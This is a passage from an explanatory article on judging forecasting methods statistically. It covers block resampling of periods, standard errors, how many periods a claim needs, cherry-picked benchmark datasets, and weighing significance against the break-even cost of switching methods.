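If neighbouring periods are related, the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive periods, because drawing single months would scatter a recession across the sample. Chiang, Hansen and Sasaki (2022), in *Standard Errors for Two-Way Clustering with Serially Correlated Time Effects*, point out that widely used standard errors for panels also ignore this dependence, since they allow for customer and period effects but not for period effects that persist. They propose a version that allows for persistence, and its confidence intervals were more reliable in their simulations.

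### Claims about new customers and future years

If the firm wants to claim that B is better for new customers, it should draw from the customers it held out of training. There are usually far fewer of these, and with 100 of them the term $V_c/N$ in the example rises from 0.002 to 0.04. If accounts in the same household or company group behave alike, the analyst should draw whole households or groups. Drawing customers from the test leaves the trained models unchanged, so it doesn't show how the result would vary if the firm had trained them on different customers. Repeating the test with other customers held out gives some idea of that.

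A claim about future years needs many periods, and the formula shows roughly how many. For a standard error of $s$, the firm needs

$$K=\frac{V_p+V_r/N}{s^2-V_c/N}$$

With 2,000 customers and the variances above, a standard error of $0.25 requires 17 independent periods and one of $0.10 requires 127. If each period is half a year, 127 periods would take more than 63 years. A firm that can't wait that long can still report the result for the years it has, and check whether B was ahead in most periods or its lead came from one or two.

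Even a long record supports only a claim about years like those in it. If the record contains no recession, resampling it cannot show which method forecasts better during one.

### Choosing the datasets

Researchers who propose a new method usually want to claim that it works on other data too, so the datasets they test on are also a sample. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change which method wins. They ran seven traditional methods and six neural networks on 13 common benchmark datasets and ranked the methods by sMAPE. They then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

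Many studies use about four datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13. Depending on which four are chosen, six of the 13 methods could come first and ten could finish in the top three. With three datasets, those counts rise to seven and twelve. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but ten methods could still finish in the top three.

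Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Someone who picked the right five datasets could make Informer look like the best method, and someone who picked the right six could do the same for TCN. ETS, a traditional method based on exponential smoothing, tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank, and its rank varied less across datasets.

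These figures show what a researcher could achieve by choosing datasets deliberately, not how often researchers do so. Someone who picks four datasets at random would find most of these winners much less often. But, as with split dates, a reader usually can't tell how researchers chose their datasets. A firm should be equally careful with a supplier that reports results for only four of its thirteen sales regions.

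The benchmark *fev-bench* deals with part of this problem by resampling its 100 tasks 1,000 times. For each pair of models, it reports a 95% interval for the win rate and for the difference in skill. If the interval for the win rate is entirely above 50%, the better model would probably still lead on a different set of similar tasks. The intervals do not measure how the result would change in other years, because each task keeps the same test periods.

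### Differences too small to matter

A difference can be statistically significant and worth nothing to the firm. With enough data, a test will detect any nonzero difference, so Islam and Mohammed recommend also looking at how far apart the methods' average ranks are. But the smallest gap that counts as significant also shrinks with more data. It was 0.92 when they used one forecast origin per customer and 0.37 when they used nearly all the origins. Average ranks also don't show how much money the difference is worth.

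It is better to decide before the test how large an improvement would justify changing methods. Suppose each dollar of error costs the firm 5 cents, and method B costs $3,000 a year more to run than A. With 2,000 customers and twelve months, B has to reduce the average error by $3,000/(2,000 × 12 × 0.05) = $2.50 per customer per month to cover its extra cost.

The firm can then compare this break-even point with a confidence interval. For the eight half-years above, the average advantage of $0.75 has a 95% interval from about −$0.07 to $1.57. The firm can't tell from this whether B is more accurate than A, but the whole interval is below $2.50, so it has good reason to keep A. If B cost $600 a year more, the break-even point would be $0.50, which is inside the interval, and the firm would need more periods to decide.

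More data could also make an improvement statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. If the standard error fell to $0.10, an advantage of $0.30 would be three standard errors from zero but would save the firm only $360 a year.
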